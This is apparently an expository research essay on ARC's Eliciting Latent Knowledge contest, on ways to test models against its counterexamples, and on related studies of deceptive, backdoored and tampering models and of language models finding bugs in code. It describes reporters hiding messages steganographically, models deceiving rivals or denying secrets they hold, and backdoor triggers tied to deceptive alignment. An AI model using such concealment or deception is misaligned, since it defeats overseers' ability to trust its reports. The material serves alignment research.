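The simplest way to break it is steganography, which means hiding a message inside something innocent. A reporter can encode a message in its choice of words or in made-up answers, as in Ought's example about the moon. ARC thought that such channels are practically always available, so a proposal that failed this way received at most a mention. The prize-winning versions included measures to close them, such as allowing only very short answers or requiring all the answers to be consistent. The breaker then needs a subtler code, in which the reporter describes a complete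 and consistent world chosen to encode the message. Even its answer about whether anyone has tampered with the camera can be part of the code. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could always do this with a reasonable amount of computation, so it treated the counterexample as relying on a substantial new assumption and paid out prizes.

Krakovna, Varma and Kumar won a prize for a strategy in this family. They split the system so that the predictor can learn about the scene only by asking the reporter questions in ordinary language. A human simulator would discard more of what the system knows, which should make the predictions worse. They gave their own counterexamples, in which the reporter could hide extra information in its answers or the predictor could ask what the input was. They suggested penalising long or unpredictable answers, and one of them agreed in the comments that this helps with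 simple codes but not with harder ones.

The other prize-winning families show how different the counterexamples can be.

**Continuity.** A robber puts a screen showing an intact diamond in front of the camera, and does it faster on each attempt. On the ninth attempt the camera just catches the screen going up, and on the tenth it doesn't. The human simulator's answer changes abruptly between the two, although the robberies are almost identical. The builder therefore penalises reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. But if the predictor stores what it knows as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters its state while greatly changing what the state means, so an honest reporter's answers have to jump too. Alignment Research Center had found no definition of continuity that clearly favoured honesty.

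**Reading less of the predictor.** The human simulator needs information about the video, while the direct translator needs facts from earlier in the predictor's reasoning. Several entrants hoped to exploit this difference by limiting how much of the predictor's internal activity the reporter can read. If the reporter chooses what to read, it may sometimes need less to work out what a person will believe than to work out what is true, and then it will be dishonest. If the builder fixes the choice in advance, an honest reporter may be unable to find the facts it needs, because the predictor might store a given fact in a different place each time. Random selections don't help if imitation needs much less information than honesty, because almost any selection that allows honesty will then also allow imitation.

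In the **compression** proposal, another model reduces the predictor's state to a summary detailed enough to answer questions but not to reconstruct the video. The builder hopes this leaves the reporter too little information to guess what a person would believe. In the counterexample, the compressing model works out which worlds a person would consider possible and assigns short codes to the likely ones, so the summary copies every human mistake. ARC conceded that the most obvious way to produce such a summary requires going through every possible world, and that compression does seem to make a dishonest reporter's job harder.

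**Hypothetical changes.** The builder makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that causes the reporter to change one answer, say from "the door is locked" to "the door is open". The rest of the prediction is then recomputed, and a person checks whether the reporter's other answers fit an open door. A bad reporter can pass by checking one small part of the state for signs of tampering. If it finds any, it decodes them into a hypothetical and answers as a person who believed that hypothetical would. Tampering with this part takes a smaller change than making the state realistically represent an open door, so the builder's procedure selects it.

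**A sequence of reporters.** The builder trains a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and adapts an honest reporter from one to the next. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe a human simulator and only 50 bits to update the honest reporter. Staying honest is then cheaper at every step. But a predictor may suddenly acquire a second way of predicting, and an honest translation of that might take 5,000 bits. Training can save 4,000 bits by keeping the honest reporter for the old way and adding a human simulator for the new one. (The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is ARC's.)

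**A human-like helper.** The predictor hands part of its work to an AI that reasons with human concepts. An honest description of the scene would let the helper do something useful, while a human simulator would have to do the helper's reasoning first. However, the helper might be more useful to the predictor if the description were false. The predictor could describe a room with a computer in the corner and say that everything depends on the computer's output. The helper would then do whatever calculation the predictor needed.

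### The remaining families

The other entries mostly met counterexamples that ARC had already published or objections that apply to a whole approach.

| Proposal | ARC's reply |
|---|---|
| Train on judgements from increasingly careful people and extrapolate to the truth | The model may learn to imitate a more careful judge who can still be fooled |
| Train in simulations where the truth is known | Building realistic enough simulations is prohibitively hard, and honesty there may not carry over to the real world |
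| Hide random parts of the input | A modified human simulator can guess what is missing |
| Reward answers that help a person predict the video | The human simulator's answers help more, because they describe a world that works as people expect |
| Train many reporters and keep those that agree | This helps only if some are already honest, and dishonest ones may agree more easily |
| Have AI assistants improve the training data | The reporter can imitate a person who has the same assistants |
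| Add sensors or make them harder to tamper with | ARC is interested in cases where nobody can prevent tampering |

The last reply is open to argument, as the dispute over hypothetical sensors shows.

### What the prizes measured

Every prize-winning family fails in some scenario that ARC describes in the same post. A prize therefore meant roughly that the breaker needed a new assumption to break the strategy. A model that always answered "broken" would get full marks on these families too.

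Verdicts also depended on when an entry arrived. Before accepting new entries, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave $11,000 to four people for ideas they had already proposed, then added the relevant counterexamples to its list. Later entrants also had to answer those counterexamples and any that ARC posted in the comments during the contest. So two people could have submitted the same strategy a month apart and received different verdicts, both correct under the rules. A model can't reproduce such verdicts unless the test includes the counterexamples that were on the list at the time.

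Some prizes rewarded other things. The rules allowed them for a proposal that came with a novel counterexample or clarified part of the problem, because the contest was partly meant to help people learn to do this kind of research. Someone with several entries didn't get a separate prize for each. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 in the first round but was ineligible because he was on ARC's board, so a dataset that recorded only payments would list his proposals as failures.

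ARC acknowledged that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, had used slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest and didn't plan to correct its mistakes. For one family of entries, the counterexample had the same structure as a published one but wasn't technically identical, and ARC found it somewhat ambiguous whether those entries deserved prizes.

One exchange beneath the Alignment Research Center's results shows how hard it would be to recover the verdicts now. An entrant argued that the listed counterexamples didn't apply to his fifth submission. ARC's respondent defended the verdict through several rounds of questions, then realised that he had been looking at the entrant's second submission. He agreed that the fifth was more promising and suggested a different counterexample, but said that it wasn't yet a formal description. A tester would have to decide whether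 the fifth submission counts as broken without help from the payment record.

### Which entries are public

ARC said in March 2022 that it wouldn't post all the submissions, but it encouraged entrants to post their own, and some did. LessWrong's list of ELK posts includes three from that month titled as contest submissions. Other entrants, including winners and people who wanted to know why they hadn't won, linked to their documents in the comments on the results.

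Public versions of the entries don't always match what ARC judged. Hoagy Cunningham's *ELK Sub – Note-taking in internal rollouts* (2022) expands his original entry and adds new replies to counterexamples, though it links to the original. Viteri's *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK* is a revised copy of a contest entry, with changes that Mark Xu requested by email. A tester who paired ARC's verdict with a revised version could mark a model wrong for not reporting a flaw that the revision had fixed.

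The full set could probably still be released, but ARC would have to ask the entrants for permission again. By entering, they agreed to let ARC post their ideas with attribution, which doesn't obviously cover giving the complete documents to a company that wants to test its models. One winner, known only as P, also asked to remain anonymous. The entrants who agreed to a release might not be typical of the whole group.

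LessWrong's list, which runs to April 2026, has no title announcing a full release of the entries or a benchmark built from them, though a company could have built such a benchmark privately.

### Three things a model may have seen

Held-out data are test items that a model hasn't seen in training. A tester has to consider whether the model has read an entry, the verdict on it, or the counterexample that defeats it.

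The third problem is the most damaging. ARC published replies to families of proposals that cover about 90 per cent of the submissions, so the answer to most unpublished entries is already public. A model can't have read an entry that never left ARC's files, but if the entry proposes rewarding varied answers, the model may well have read that such reporters can randomise. Only about 20 of the 197 entries fall outside these families, and some of those may have been left out because they were too unusual or unclear to classify.

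Ought's date limit on web pages avoided the problem in 2022 because it fell just before ARC posted its results. The same limit no longer works for a model whose training data run into 2025 or 2026. Leaving out the results post wouldn't be enough, because other websites carry copies and the ELK report already contains many of the counterexamples. Turner's *ELK Proposal* (2022) is another kind of leak, since it presents a strategy and acknowledges that several plausible counterexamples still break it.

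To look for contamination, a tester can give the model only a winner's name and ask what that person proposed. If it connects Sam Marks with continuity, it has some memory of the results. The tester can also give it the first half of one of ARC's counterexamples and see whether it reproduces the second half word for word. Finding neither sign is only weak evidence that the model is uncontaminated, because a model can learn an argument without being able to recite it or remember whose it was.

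Comparing scores on public and unpublished entries is more informative, provided both groups contain the same families and are equally difficult. But the comparison needs many entries, because with 50 in each group and accuracy around 60 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points. And if the model learned the answers to both groups from ARC's post, the scores may not differ.

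### Rewriting the entries

The easiest remedy is to change the story. A tester could replace the diamond with grain in a silo and the camera with satellite pictures, and reword the strategy. A model that recognised only the SmartVault story would then lose its advantage.

A model that had learned the underlying argument would keep it even if the wording changed. Qwen's gains from training on expert ratings survived rewording, which is indirect evidence that what a model learns from examples can easily do the same.

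It is more effective to change the assumptions so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. Consider the proposal to reward varied answers. When a pair of scenes has the same video and actions but a different outcome, the direct translator can earn the reward and the ordinary human simulator can't. The strategy fails only because training might produce a third reporter that uses the predictor's internal state to randomise. A tester can rule this out with two stipulations:

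- Training always produces either the direct translator or the ordinary human simulator.
- The training scenes include such pairs, and the reward outweighs every other difference between these two reporters.

Now training produces the honest reporter and the strategy works, but a model that has memorised the reply about random seeds will still classify the strategy as broken.

The sequence of reporters can be changed in the same way. If the first reporter is honest and each honest update takes fewer bits than switching to any dishonest reporter, training never favors a switch. In the invented example, each update takes 50 bits and switching to the human simulator takes 1,000, so the tester would state that no update will ever take more than 50 bits and that switching to any other dishonest reporter takes at least 1,000. As with the other sound proposals in the test, the tester needs to disguise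 these changed items and pair them with the originals.

The weakness of this method is that someone has to check that the changed strategy works. Each stipulation rules out one way the strategy could fail, but the tester may have missed another, so experts should read any counterexample to a supposedly sound item before marking the counterexample wrong.

### Commissioning new entries

A tester could also pay people for new strategies and leave them unpublished. That would keep the text private, at least until someone sent it to a model whose developer stores the conversation, but the ideas might not be new. The Alignment Research Center found that most entries to the prize explored approaches it had already considered, and it had underestimated how much different people's proposals would overlap. A second contest on the same problem would probably bring in many of the same families of strategies.

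It would also be expensive. ARC paid about $1,400 for each entry it received, not counting its researchers' time, and only 16 per cent of the entries won prizes. At those rates, collecting 100 prize-winning strategies would take about 600 entries and $860,000. It would be cheaper to ask a few people who know ELK well to write strategies for a changed version of the problem, in which ARC's published replies no longer give the answer.

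### How much 197 entries could show

Suppose a tester had all the entries with accurate verdicts and asked a model to predict which ones won prizes. Since 165 of the 197 didn't, a program that always answered "no prize" would be right 84 per cent of the time. If the model had to predict whether an entry received any award, always answering "no" would be right 72 per cent of the time.

When a model gets a proportion *p* of *n* independent items right, the 95 per cent margin is approximately

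1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

At 60 per cent accuracy on 197 items, this margin of error is about 7 points. That would be small enough to show that the model was far worse than the program. A model would need to get about 89 per cent right to be clearly better than the program.

The tester could use only the 56 entries that received an award and ask the model to tell prizes from honourable mentions. This would remove most of the imbalance, but the margin of error on a score of 60 per cent would grow to 13 points. A program that always answered "prize" would be right 57 per cent of the time, so the tester couldn't distinguish a model that scored 60 per cent from that program or from a coin toss.

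These margins are too small because the entries aren't independent. A model that understands the steganography counterexample will probably get most entries in that family right. Statisticians often correct for such groups by dividing the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average group size and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are. ARC's post covers about 177 entries in roughly 16 families, or 11 per family. If ρ were 0.2, a modest guess, the divisor would be 3 and the 197 entries would be equivalent to about 66 independent ones. The margin would then be 12 points instead of 7, and larger if most entries belonged to a few families.

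### A design that could work

A usable test would use the contest's families of strategies but new items. A tester could start by writing 100 new strategies, with no more than about six from any family and some that fit none of them. Each strategy would appear in two versions, one that fails and one that succeeds because its assumptions are different. The story would also be new, and nobody would publish the items or the answers.

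Each item would list counterexamples that the model may treat as known. The model would have to say whether one of them defeats the strategy and explain how. If none does, it could offer a new counterexample and identify the extra assumption it needs, or answer "no break found". This would keep the distinction behind ARC's prizes but remove their dependence on the date, because every model would work from the same list.

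The answers would come from at least two experts, who would judge each item before and after discussion, as the LMCA raters did. ARC's old decisions could serve as a check on the experts. If enough entrants consented, the experts could judge a sample of the original entries using the counterexamples available at the time, without seeing who had won. Low agreement with ARC would mean that even a very good model couldn't predict the prizes reliably.

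If the tester marks each pair of versions as one item, a score of 60 per cent on 100 independent strategies would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Halving that margin would take 400 strategies. The public entries could form a separate practice set. A model that did much better on them than on new strategies of similar difficulty would probably be drawing on what it had read.

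## Can rounds of the game be checked by machine?

A program can judge a round without experts if the players write down the whole world, the rules of the training strategy and the exact question. Christiano and colleagues hold even their informal rounds to this standard in principle. In practice, people can fully write down only tiny worlds, and these can easily leave out the hard part of ELK.

### A vault with three facts

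Suppose the SmartVault has only three yes/no facts. D is whether the diamond is in the vault, T is whether somebody has tampered with the camera, and C is whether the camera shows a diamond. The camera shows one if the diamond is there or if somebody has tampered, so

C = D or T.

The predictor knows all three facts, and the owner wants a reporter that answers the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" As in the first round of the ELK report, the builder trains only on scenes that people can label correctly, which here means scenes without tampering. Compare a reporter that repeats C with one that reports D:

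| D | T | C | In training? | Repeats C | Reports D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no | **yes** | **no** |
| yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The two reporters agree in training and differ only when the diamond is gone and somebody has tampered with the camera. The one that repeats C is a miniature human simulator, and the one that reports D is the direct translator.

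To claim a counterexample, the breaker submits a reporter and a case. The judging program accepts if four things are true:

1. The case obeys the law C = D or T.
2. The builder's rules allow the reporter.
3. The reporter gives the correct answer in every training case.
4. In the submitted case, the reporter's answer differs from D.

For the reporter that repeats C, the program only has to look up three answers. It doesn't have to determine whether the model understands the question or knows the truth, because the setup specifies both.

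The program can also list every possible reporter. D and T determine C, so a reporter answers yes or no in each of the four cases, which gives 16 possible reporters. Training fixes the answers in two cases and leaves four reporters: "D", "D or T" (the same as C), "D and not T", and "exactly one of D and T". Only "D" is honest in all four cases. "Exactly one of D and T" is wrong whenever there is tampering.

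### The builder adds a rule

The builder now forbids the reporter from reading C, hoping it will have to rely on the diamond itself. The breaker submits the reporter "D or T", which uses the other two facts to work out what the camera would show, and the program accepts it on the same case as before. ARC used much the same method to break a contest proposal that involved hiding parts of the input.

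If the builder also limits the reporter to reading a single fact, six reporters remain: D, T, their opposites, "always yes" and "always no". Only D is right in both training cases, so the program finds no counterexample. The builder has won outright, because the program has tried all six reporters.

Listing every reporter soon becomes impractical, since five independent facts give 32 cases and about 4.3 billion reporters. A tester would then use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions without trying every combination.

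### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Computer scientists already use a fully automated version of the game to write programs that meet a specification. It is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, and it is a common method of program synthesis. A synthesiser proposes a program that is correct on all the examples collected so far. A verifier, often a solver, then looks for an input on which the program breaks the specification. If it finds one, the synthesiser adds that input to the examples and repairs the program or proposes a new one. The loop ends when the verifier shows that no failing input exists or when the synthesiser runs out of candidates. If there are infinitely many candidates or inputs, the loop may never end.

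In the vault, the specification requires the answer to equal D in all four cases. Starting from the two training cases, the synthesiser might propose C. The verifier returns the case with tampering and no diamond, where the answer should be "no". The synthesiser then proposes "D and not T", which fits all three examples, and the verifier returns the case with tampering and a diamond. Only D fits all four cases, and the verifier finds no counterexample to it.

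This was easy because each failing case came with its correct answer. The SmartVault's owner can't get that answer, since no one can label undetectable tampering. An ELK builder therefore can't add the counterexample to the training data, and has to change the rules by which training chooses a reporter. The loop still works, but it has to search over training strategies instead of reporters. A strategy S survives if, for every reporter R,

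(S allows R, and R is right in every training case) implies (R is right in every possible case).

The verifier searches for a reporter and a case that violate this condition. People check counterexamples to ordinary code more simply, by running the program on the failing input.

### Trained models with known answers

Researchers have also built versions of ELK from real neural networks, where they know the right answers and can withhold them from the method they are testing. The version closest to the toy vault is in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). Each example is a short Python program in which a list, the vault, initially contains a diamond object. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code, which may remove the diamond, add a decoy or change the vault's printed description. The program then measures the greatest shine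 and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and checks whether the printed description contains "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector has rigged the other two measurements, so all three indicate that the diamond is still there.

The training data contain 5,000 trusted examples, where the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10 per cent of the untrusted examples, all three measurements are positive but the diamond is gone. A detection method is given the measurements but not the true answers. Its score is an AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random example with a real diamond above a random example with faked measurements. Guessing would score 0.5.

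Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault dataset, but the results section and the summary table are inconsistent about whether any came close to a classifier trained on the true answers. The other three datasets were harder. One contains stories about AI systems with profit targets, some of which plan to deceive the auditor, and the best method was far from perfect on it. In another, the task is to judge whether code that passes its tests is correct, and no method closed much of the gap between the baselines and a classifier trained on the true answers.

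One of the more successful methods looks for disagreement between measurements, a clue that the toy vault lacks. If the measurements disagree, somebody has probably tried to tamper with them and only partly succeeded. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise this partial tampering, and then used it to look for cases where every measurement had been tampered with.

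Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentions Bob. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained eight models on each of 12 datasets, then trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. On Alice's questions, the correct answer and the model's own output are the same, so a probe could learn to track either one, which is the same ambiguity as in the vault.

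The probes mostly tracked the truth. The best method had an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, compared with a floor of 0.53 for a probe that follows Bob and a ceiling of 0.87 for one trained on the truth. It therefore recovered about 75 per cent of the gap. It worked best in the middle layers, and in later layers the probes sometimes followed the output instead. A separate detector, which had seen only Alice's easy questions, could also distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. These results suggest that training often produces a fairly good reporter, at least in these models, which the worst-case game doesn't take into account. They don't refute the breaker, who only claims that training could produce a bad one.

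In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) has a model report a secret bit truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals. If D is the bit and T is whether the listener is a rival, the prescribed answer is "exactly one of D and T", which is one of the four reporters that survive training in the toy vault. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer, because the two are the same for allies. Jayabahu tested this on a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals every time. At the model's last layer, the probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, which means it ranked nearly every pair of examples with different bits backwards. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000, so the model still represented the true bit.

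The second probe had about twice as many examples, and it had correct labels for the deceptive cases, which the owner of the SmartVault can't get. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probe may have read a retained copy of it. None of the models tested deceived rivals reliably when they had to infer the bit. The reversal didn't appear in two other models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and the probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969. So the ambiguity in the training data doesn't determine which reporter will result from training.

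### Does the model know the answer?

Replacing the toy vault with a trained model adds a problem, because what the model knows can no longer be stipulated. An ELK counterexample requires the model to know that its answer is wrong, and researchers who train a model to say something false can't assume that it still believes the truth. Cooney, Africa and Irving give an example in *Did you lie?* (2026) of a model trained to claim that the sky is green, which may have come to believe this or may have learned the answer as a reflex. They reviewed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

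Some of those earlier models came from research on ELK. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, and recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internals. In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), they trained three families of models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One family answered as if the user were female but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective technique for recovering the secrets was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue.

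Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. When one of these models translates "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine form. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing, and does so. The researchers measured lie detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. Two existing detectors scored 0.52 and 0.50, and a new probe scored 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

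They acknowledge that this is circular, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. A machine can therefore check whether a detector's output matches the answer key, but people have to decide whether the key is right. Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, also shows the limits of reading transcripts. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a language model acting as judge was the strongest detector overall, but it failed on a dataset where an answer is a lie only if the model that gave it knows it is false. Only a probe trained on the benchmark caught those lies.

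Some also argue that researchers can study ELK without training special models, by asking whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. A model that reaches a convenient answer through one line of reasoning and then writes out a different justification has much the same fault as a human simulator, since its report is disconnected from what goes on inside. This fault occurs naturally in current models, so researchers can learn what causes it and which remedies work. Making a model consistent wouldn't be enough, because it could consistently report a human's picture of the world instead of its own.

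In the toy vault, the corresponding test holds T at "yes" and changes D. The camera shows a diamond both times, so the human simulator's answer stays the same, while the direct translator's changes. To run this test on a real model, someone has to find D inside it, which is a large part of ELK. Even faithful reasoning might omit facts that the model knows but didn't use. The argument also requires that the causes of unfaithfulness in today's models still operate in much more capable ones. Work on faithfulness seems more likely to show that a proposed solution fails than that it would keep working.

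### ARC's attacker and defender

ARC itself later studied a related problem as a mathematical game. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on a particular input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game for any class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a function *f* from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
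2. A trigger *x*\* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function *f*\* from the class that differs from *f* at *x*\* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who knew it in advance could win by forcing the defender to guess. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all the others. The attacker could choose an *f* that outputs 1 on the trigger, and then an *f*\* that outputs 1 on some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function with its 1 in a random place, together with a random input, and couldn't tell which function it was.

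Decision trees show how a defender can win. A decision tree is a branching series of yes/no questions about an input, and each path through it ends at a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose the trees have at most 100 leaves, inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, and ε is one in a million. The trigger follows a path of some length *a* in *f* and *b* in *f*\*. At least a fraction 2^−(*a*+*b*) of inputs follow both paths, and the two trees give different answers on all of them. For the trees to disagree on less than one in a million inputs, *a* + *b* must be at least 20, so one of the paths has at least 10 steps.

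The defender therefore rejects whenever the given input takes 10 or more steps through the given tree. A random input does so in *f* at most 100 times in 1,024, or about 10 per cent, which limits false alarms. The defender misses a backdoor only if the trigger's long path was in *f*, and because the trigger was random, that also happens at most 10 per cent of the time. So the defender wins at least 90 per cent of games and only has to follow a single path through the tree in each.

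For general circuits, the result is the opposite. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can scramble the function so that no defender with a realistic amount of computation does noticeably better than guessing. Between these two cases, Christiano and colleagues prove that if a program can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, then a defender can efficiently protect that class. The defender uses examples to predict the function's output at the given input, repeats this with fresh examples, and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the actual output.

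These proofs settle the formal game, but they were motivated by deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively when it sees signs that it is in training and uncooperatively otherwise. The cooperative model corresponds to *f*, the deceptive one to *f*\*, and an input that reveals the deception to *x*\*. The researchers point out a flaw in this analogy. The attacker's method has to work for a random trigger, but the occasions for deception are not random, because they depend on the model's architecture and training. A defence that relies on learning may be exploiting that difference, and a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model. The researchers have more hope for defences that inspect how a function reaches its answer, as the one for decision trees does.

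The obfuscation result may also be too pessimistic. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling, although a trained network could still be hard to read without it. A real defender might have a complete record of the model's training, which the defender in the game lacks.

### What a proof assistant can certify

A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs that people or AI systems write in a formal language. A fairly small program at its core verifies that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Lean would add little in the toy vault, because a program can try all the cases. It becomes useful when a claim covers infinitely many cases. Suppose the owner installs *n* cameras, each of which shows a diamond whenever D or T is true. Lean could certify that, for every *n*, a reporter that repeats the first camera is right in training and wrong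 when somebody has tampered and the diamond is gone. It could also certify theorems like ARC's, once someone had written out the definitions and the proof.

A builder-breaker test needs sound proposals as controls. Machine-checked proofs would help with these, because a checked proof rules out every failure that the formal statement covers.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. If someone defined an honest reporter as one that always agrees with the camera, Lean would accept a valid proof that the human simulator is honest. That mistake is easy to spot, but a formalisation can look much more faithful and still omit the hard part of the problem.

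### The same vault, stored differently

The builder won the toy game by forbidding the reporter to read C and allowing it to read only one fact. This was possible because the formalisation gave the predictor a variable that stands for the diamond. Suppose the predictor instead stores two facts, P and Q, where P is "exactly one of D and T is true" and Q is the same as T.

| D | T | P | Q | Camera (P or Q) |
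|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

This predictor contains the same information and forecasts the camera equally well. But the only reporter that satisfies the builder's rules and fits the training cases is now P, which is wrong whenever somebody has tampered. The honest reporter must answer "yes" when P and Q differ, so it needs to use both facts, which the builder's rule forbids.

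There are 24 ways to store D and T in two yes/no variables without losing information. The builder's rules guarantee honesty in 8 of them, where the variables are D and T or their opposites. In another 8, the predictor stores D and P (or their opposites), and training can't distinguish the two. In the remaining 8, the rules exclude the honest reporter. The program's acceptance of the builder's strategy was therefore correct only for the one way of storing the facts that it had been given. The person who wrote down the toy world had already translated between the predictor's concepts and the owner's, and that translation is the step that defeats the builder's fourth strategy in the ELK report.

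Requiring a strategy to work for all 24 ways of storing the facts would correct this, but then no strategy can win. If we swap the codes for the two cases with tampering in any of the 24, the training cases keep their codes and labels, and the camera still shows a diamond in both swapped cases. The builder can't see any difference, so the strategy must allow the same reporters as before, although the correct answers for the two swapped codes have changed places.

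A proof assistant could certify this argument too, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that ELK is impossible. Once somebody has tampered, the camera in the toy vault shows a diamond whether or not there is one. Keeping track of the diamond then does nothing to help a predictor that only has to forecast the camera image, and the predictor "knows" D only because the setup stipulates it. The ELK researchers look for knowledge of facts that have roughly understandable effects and improve the model's predictions. A builder might be able to use those effects, but the toy vault leaves them out. Roger and colleagues noticed a similar omission in two of their own datasets, where failed tampering leaves no strong evidence, and judged those datasets considerably less realistic for that reason.

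Formal rounds would still need experts to compare the formal problem with the informal one, preferably before anyone plays. If a model does the formalising, the tester should score that step separately, because the model could make every round easy to win by defining a world in which the diamond already has a label.

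## How good are language models at finding counterexamples and flaws?

Language models are now good at finding counterexamples that a program can check. In 2026 they answered mathematical questions that had been open since 2009, and in one test the best model found counterexamples for nearly two thirds of a set of faulty computer programs. There is much less evidence about how well they find objections that only a person can check, including objections to alignment proposals.

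### Breaking computer programs

On the programming contest website Codeforces, a contestant's program has to give the right answer for every permitted input, and other contestants can "hack" it by submitting an input on which it fails. Suppose a program meant to find the largest number in a list starts with 0 as its best guess and replaces the guess whenever it reaches a bigger number. It works for most lists, but for the list −3, −5 it outputs 0 instead of −3, which anyone can check by running it.

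Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, turned this into a test called REFUTE. They took 647 problems from contests held between January 2024 and January 2025, then dropped 152 that needed special grading and 92 that were too easy. For each of the remaining 403, they chose one wrong program. Their first preference was for programs that had passed all the organisers' tests before a human hacker broke them, and their second was for programs that had passed many tests before failing. They then had a model write random tests without seeing the wrong programs, and removed the 58 programs that these tests broke. They also removed 21 that contained a deliberate bug, probably planted as bait for hackers, which left 324.

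The model being tested receives the problem and the wrong program, and writes a short program that prints an input. A script checks that this input obeys the rules of the problem. The wrong program and the organisers' correct solution then both run on the input, which counts as a counterexample if their outputs differ.

OpenAI's o3-mini broke 8.6 per cent of the programs with simple instructions and 8.9 per cent when it also saw worked examples. DeepSeek-R1 broke 5.8 per cent, or 8.6 per cent when it could run code before answering. Yet Sinha and colleagues estimated from the models' contest ratings that o3-mini could have solved about 49 per cent of the same problems from scratch, and R1 about 44 per cent. Seeing the correct solution raised o3-mini's success rate only to 9.3 per cent.

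The contrast between solving and breaking arises partly because the researchers screened out the programs that were easiest to break. If they had kept the 58 programs that random tests broke, and o3-mini had broken every one, its success rate would still have been only about 23 per cent. But they also picked a wrong program that was especially hard to break for each problem, and nobody can tell from their results how much that lowered the rate.

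These models are now old, and later tests have produced much higher scores. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, June 2025) introduced TestCase-Eval, which uses 200 wrong submissions for each of 500 Codeforces problems. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, February 2026) describes an agent that studies a program, runs experiments on it and makes several attempts to break it.

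| Test | Programs to break | What counts as a failure | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFUTE | Chosen because they were hard to break | Wrong output | o3-mini, 9% |
| TestCase-Eval | Sampled from 100,000 wrong submissions | Wrong output, a crash, or too much time or memory | Qwen3-32B, 44% |
| CodeHacker | Passed a weak set of tests but failed the official one | Wrong output, a crash, or too much time or memory | DeepSeek V3.2, 65% |

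The rise from 9 to 65 per cent therefore doesn't show how much models have improved, although some of it probably reflects real improvement. Qwen3-32B broke 44 per cent of the programs in TestCase-Eval but only 24 per cent in CodeHacker, even though it had the agent's tools there. This suggests that CodeHacker's programs are harder to break, which makes DeepSeek V3.2's score more impressive. Two human experts did better than any model on TestCase-Eval, breaking 93 per cent of the programs they attempted, though on a sample of only 20 problems.

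### Searching for a failure and understanding it

A breaker can find a failing input by trying thousands of candidates or by working out what is wrong with the program. The first method isn't available in ELK, where a breaker has no program that can test thousands of candidate scenarios.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether models could find counterexamples by searching. Each model wrote a random input generator and a slow but simple solution to the problem, then looked for an input on which the solution and the incorrect program disagreed. With this method, o3-mini found counterexamples to 8.3 per cent of the programs, about as many as before, though many of the programs were different. For another 32 per cent, it reported a false counterexample because its simple solution was wrong. At most about one in five of its claimed counterexamples was real.

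The search did better when it could use the organisers' correct solution as a reliable check. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering, then broke 15.1 per cent of the programs, up from 2.4 per cent with simple instructions. This was the highest rate in the study. The check helped DeepSeek-V3 more than extended reasoning had helped the other models.

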